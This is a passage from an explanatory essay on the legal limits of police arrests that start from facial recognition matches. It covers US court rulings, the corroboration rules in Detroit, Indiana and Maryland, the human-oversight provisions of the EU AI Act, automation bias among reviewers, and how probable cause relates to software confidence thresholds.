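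Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 (ID Tech gives the year as 2024), and he spent more than two weeks in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2025, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

According to ID Tech, Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". A warrant normally helps protect an officer from such a lawsuit, because a judge has already reviewed the evidence. But Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no judge would have issued this warrant if Kilmer had explained how he chose Osorio.

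Meredith also compared an unverified match to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. That goes too far, since face recognition does much better than chance and a match from a small database can be strong evidence. But the judge who signed the warrant did not know there was a match, so could not assess how strong it was.

Kilmer denies wrongdoing and claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Meredith denied him immunity at this stage, when a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Kilmer can raise the defence again after the evidence has been gathered. The ruling does not bind other courts. It also does not settle how much corroboration an officer needs, because the match in this case had none.

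### A match and a witness

A Detroit case suggests that the law may do very little to limit arrests that start from a match. Police ran petrol station video through face recognition, then put an old photo of Porcha Woodruff in a lineup, and a carjacking victim picked her. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025), the judge found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The officer was also not immediately aware of any evidence that would have ruled her out. Her lawyer said he would appeal.

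The ACLU (2024) had argued in a brief in her case that a witness identification based only on a face recognition result is inherently suggestive. Dillon's case showed that a witness who picks a look-alike may add almost no evidence beyond the match. Yet the two rulings together leave an officer who obtains such a pick much safer legally than one who has only the match.

### What Detroit and Indiana require

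Detroit accepted a stricter rule in June 2024, after Woodruff's arrest, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. The settlement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), and the court can enforce it until June 2028. To make an arrest or request a warrant, police need "additional independent reliable evidence" beyond a match and a lineup pick. They also need an independent and reliable basis for holding the lineup.

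The police directive lists phone data, DNA, a timeline and eyewitness testimony as examples of other ways to establish probable cause. Since a lineup pick is not enough, "eyewitness testimony" presumably means stronger evidence, such as testimony from a witness who already knew the suspect and named him before seeing any photograph. The directive does not define "independent" or "reliable", so an officer could read it differently.

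Detroit also limits searches to investigations of robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide and first-degree home invasion. Police had arrested Williams over stolen watches, so his case would no longer qualify, and neither would Osorio's.

Indiana's law took effect on July 1, 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025). Its text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Use of facial recognition technology*, forbids a lineup after a match unless "other evidence" supports a belief that the suspect committed the crime, which prevents arrests based only on a match and a lineup. The section does not mention arrests, so an officer who arrested someone on the match alone would not breach it, although Meredith's reasoning would count against that officer.

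| Rule | What it forbids | What counts as corroboration |
|---|---|---|
| Detroit settlement | A lineup based on a match alone; an arrest or warrant request based on a match and a lineup | Independent, reliable evidence besides the lineup, with probable cause established by methods other than face recognition |
| Indiana law | A lineup based on a match alone | Any other evidence that supports a belief in the suspect's guilt |
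| Maryland law | Using a match as the sole basis for probable cause or a positive identification | "Additional, independently obtained evidence" that establishes probable cause or a positive identification |

Maryland's wording leaves open whether a lineup held after a match counts as independent evidence. The ACLU of Maryland has urged the state police to specify that it does not.

Detroit and Maryland require the extra evidence to establish probable cause (or, in Maryland, a positive identification), while Indiana requires only some other evidence that supports a belief in the suspect's guilt before police hold a lineup. The chance that a candidate is the culprit depends heavily on how strong that evidence is. In the earlier example of a statewide search, a candidate had a 2.5% chance of being the culprit, or odds of 1 to 39. If the culprit and the candidate both drive white cars, and so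 does one innocent candidate in three, the odds rise to 3 to 39, or about a 7% chance. If instead the candidate's phone was at the scene, which would be true of only one innocent candidate in 1,000, the odds rise to 1,000 to 39, or about a 96% chance. An officer in Indiana could cite either fact to justify a lineup, but in Detroit or Maryland the white car would almost certainly not be enough for an arrest.

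There is little evidence on whether officers follow these rules. Detroit promised to audit, within 180 days, the arrests and warrants that followed face recognition leads between February 2017 and August 2023. Auditors were to look for independent evidence in each case and notify the prosecutor where there was none. Neither the audit's results nor any figures on compliance in Indiana seem to be public.

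The penalties differ too. Detroit treats a violation as major misconduct, punishable by dismissal. According to FindLaw's *Indiana Code Title 35. Criminal Law and Procedure § 35-33-4.5-7*, a defendant in Indiana can use a violation to support a claim of misidentification, but that section does not automatically exclude the lineup from evidence. It also lets police use an alternative procedure approved by the state's training board when the normal one is impracticable.

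### What the judge sees

Detroit police must attach a report on the face recognition lead to any request for a warrant against the person it names. The report has to include:

- the picture they searched with, before and after any enhancement
- anything about it that makes the result less reliable, such as poor light or a turned face
- the date of the photograph that matched
- the number and dates of the same person's other photographs in the database.

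The last item is unusually informative because it can count against the match, as when the database holds five other photographs of the suspect and the software ranked only an old one highly. The report must also explain that every result is false if the culprit has no photograph in the database. But the directive's list of disclosures leaves out how many other people the search returned and how they scored. A judge in Osorio's case would have needed to know about the man on Facebook.

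Without such a rule, police can leave the software out of the case file. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes cases built around evidence that police found later, such as a vehicle or a confession, with no record of the software that first led them to the suspect. Dillon's lawyers made a related allegation in a proposed new complaint on November 30, 2026, that police also withheld contradictory face recognition results from the judge (Torpey, 2026, *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested*).

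Police can also lose a conviction if they hide their use of the software. Cleveland police searched the home of a man named Tolbert and found evidence that led to a murder charge, but they had not told the judge who issued the search warrant about the face recognition result. The trial judge suppressed the evidence, and prosecutors appealed, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns about use facial recognition technology*.

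Defence lawyers need the same information. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that the Detroit settlement requires police and prosecutors to tell the defence when face recognition was used as evidence.

### The police case for leads

None of these rules stops police from running a search and following up the result. Police have a good argument for keeping that freedom, since a clear picture may be their only way to identify a robber. They already treat anonymous tips this way. In Florida v. J.L. (2000), the Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip that a young man was carrying a gun did not by itself justify stopping and searching him, but officers could still have watched him and looked for other evidence.

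Under the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy, a match is a lead and does not establish probable cause. Police may also use the software to identify missing people, the dead, and people who cannot identify themselves.

The harder objection is that strict corroboration rules will end some good cases. After a street robbery, police may have only a video still and the victim's memory. In Detroit and Indiana, they could not show the victim a lineup on the match alone, even if the software had found the right man. A lineup might also have cleared a man the software had wrongly matched. Losing the lineup matters when the match is strong. When the candidate is one of dozens of look-alikes from a statewide search, the victim's identification would be such weak evidence that police lose mainly an arrest they had no good reason to make. An officer usually cannot tell which situation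 applies, so the strict rule is preferable until the software's reports make the difference clear.

### Europe's rules for the tool and its operator

The American rules restrict what officers do with a match, while the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, also regulates the software and the agency that uses it (the "deployer"). For systems the Act classes as high-risk, Article 13 requires developers to give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, what could reduce it and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must also help deployers interpret the output. A good manual could meet these requirements, because the article does not require a calibrated confidence level with each result.

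Article 14 covers human oversight and mentions automation bias by name. Developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly and disregard it when necessary. Awareness may not be enough, since Skitka's students knew their computer aid could fail and still followed it.

The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for a face from security footage. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate. The safeguard may therefore be missing where a false match could lead to an arrest.

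A provision in Article 26 is closer to Meredith's ruling. When police search recorded footage for a face, they may not rely solely on the output to make any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person. Like the Kentucky ruling, the provision does not define how much more evidence they need.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses discussed here. The Act's restrictions on live face recognition by police, including a ban on adverse decisions based solely on a live match, have applied since February 2025.

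Species identifiers appear to fall outside the high-risk rules. The Act's list of border uses covers software that assesses or identifies people, such as systems that score travellers for security risk. Its list of police uses includes software that evaluates the reliability of evidence, which might cover some forensic programs. A scanner that identifies a plank's species for a customs officer fits neither list, nor does a luggage scanner that looks for seahorses, unless it also scores the traveller. The timber inspector, who may have no other way to check the answer, is therefore not guaranteed the information that Article 13 guarantees to police using face recognition.

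### Why two reviewers may count as one

Detroit requires two examiners and a supervisor to approve a lead, and the EU AI Act requires two people to verify an identification. How much the second person adds depends on how often they catch the first one's mistakes.

Suppose the software returns 100 innocent look-alikes and the first reviewer wrongly accepts 30. If the second reviewer also accepts 30% of those, nine remain. But if the second reviewer sees the same score and the first reviewer's signature, and accepts 80% of them, 24 remain. Each of those has two signatures, which will look much more convincing to a judge than one.

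The second case is probably closer to normal practice. In Skitka's research, two-person crews did no better than people working alone. In the face comparison experiment, a label from another person swayed volunteers as much as one from a computer.

Agencies can reduce this problem by hiding the first reviewer's decision as well as the score. The EU Act requires "separate" verification, but its preamble allows one of the two people to be the system's operator, who has normally seen the score. Even reviewers who don't know each other's decisions look at the same picture, so both may misidentify a man who closely resembles the culprit.

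### The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence

The committee that drafts the US federal courts' evidence rules has proposed Rule 707, which would cover machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. A court could admit such evidence only if it met the standard for expert testimony, whose requirements include sufficient data and reliable methods applied reliably to the case. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

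The committee published the proposal in August 2025, and public comment closed in February 2026. The rule has not taken effect, and the earliest it could is December 1, 2027, if it receives every approval.

Rule 707 would do little for someone in Osorio's position. Apart from the rules on privilege, the federal rules of evidence do not apply when a judge decides whether to issue a warrant, and most defendants never go to trial. An expert usually presents DNA results, so the existing rule already covers them. Rule 707 would matter most if prosecutors began to offer a program's output at trial and had only an officer introduce it.

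### Why no threshold equals probable cause

American courts have declined to say what probability amounts to probable cause, so a developer cannot take a tool's threshold from their rulings. In Maryland v. Pringle (2003), the Supreme Court called the standard "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". Police had found cocaine in a car with three men, none of whom admitted the drugs were his, and the Court upheld the arrest of one of them. If only one man was guilty, the average chance for each was one in three, but the case does not set a threshold of 33% because the Court thought the men might well have been acting together.

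Abelson (2025), in *The Fourth Amendment's Hidden Intrusion Doctrine*, argues that no single number could be right. The Supreme Court officially applies the same standard to searches, seizures and arrests, but she finds that it implicitly takes into account how intrusive the action is. Decision theory gives the same advice. If acting against an innocent person causes harm H, and failing to act against a guilty one causes harm L, the officer should act only when the probability of guilt is above

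H ÷ (H + L).

The figures below are invented, except that the third row repeats the losses from the earlier timber example.

| Action | Harm if the person is innocent (H) | Harm of failing to act if guilty (L) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a bag | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Hold a shipment | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Seize a shipment | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Arrest a person | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Someone still has to choose H and L. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026) argues that tuning an alert threshold can show how many false alarms each setting produces but cannot determine how much uncertainty society should tolerate. The law may also accept a lower probability than the 90% in the last row. In 1983, four Supreme Court justices wrote that probable cause does not require a belief to be more likely true than false.

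If that is right, a calibrated tool that displayed 60% could meet the standard numerically, but Meredith's ruling would still forbid an arrest based on its result alone. Brennan-Marquez gives a reason for such a limit in *Plausible Cause*, where he argues that probable cause depends on explanation rather than statistics. Police must be able to explain why the facts suggest wrongdoing, so that a judge can examine their reasoning. *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, a reply to his article, finds merit in this account but argues that his case against machines rests on an unrealistic hypothetical device.

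Requiring an explanation would have helped Osorio, because Kilmer would have had to say why he chose Osorio over the other man. It would help less when a wrong explanation is easy to give, such as "the faces look alike" or "the pores match the reference picture". A judge therefore needs the tool's track record in the field as well as the officer's reasons.

Crespo's *Probable Cause Pluralism* separates the credibility of whoever makes a claim from the degree of certainty that the law should demand. A tool's credibility depends on how often it has been right in similar conditions. The Supreme Court's closest precedent is Florida v. Harris (2013), which concerned a drug-sniffing dog. The Court held that a dog's success in controlled tests can be enough to trust its alert, unless the defendant offers conflicting evidence. Field records usually matter less, the Court reasoned, because officers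 never learn of the drugs a dog misses, and an apparent false alarm may be a response to drugs that are no longer there.

That reasoning applies poorly to identification software. A laboratory can establish what wood a plank is, so it can confirm whether a field identification was wrong. The Ghana scanner's accuracy fell from 97% in the laboratory to 72% in use. A court that treated the scanner like a dog could accept the 97% figure and learn of the 72% figure only if the importer's lawyer knew to ask for it.
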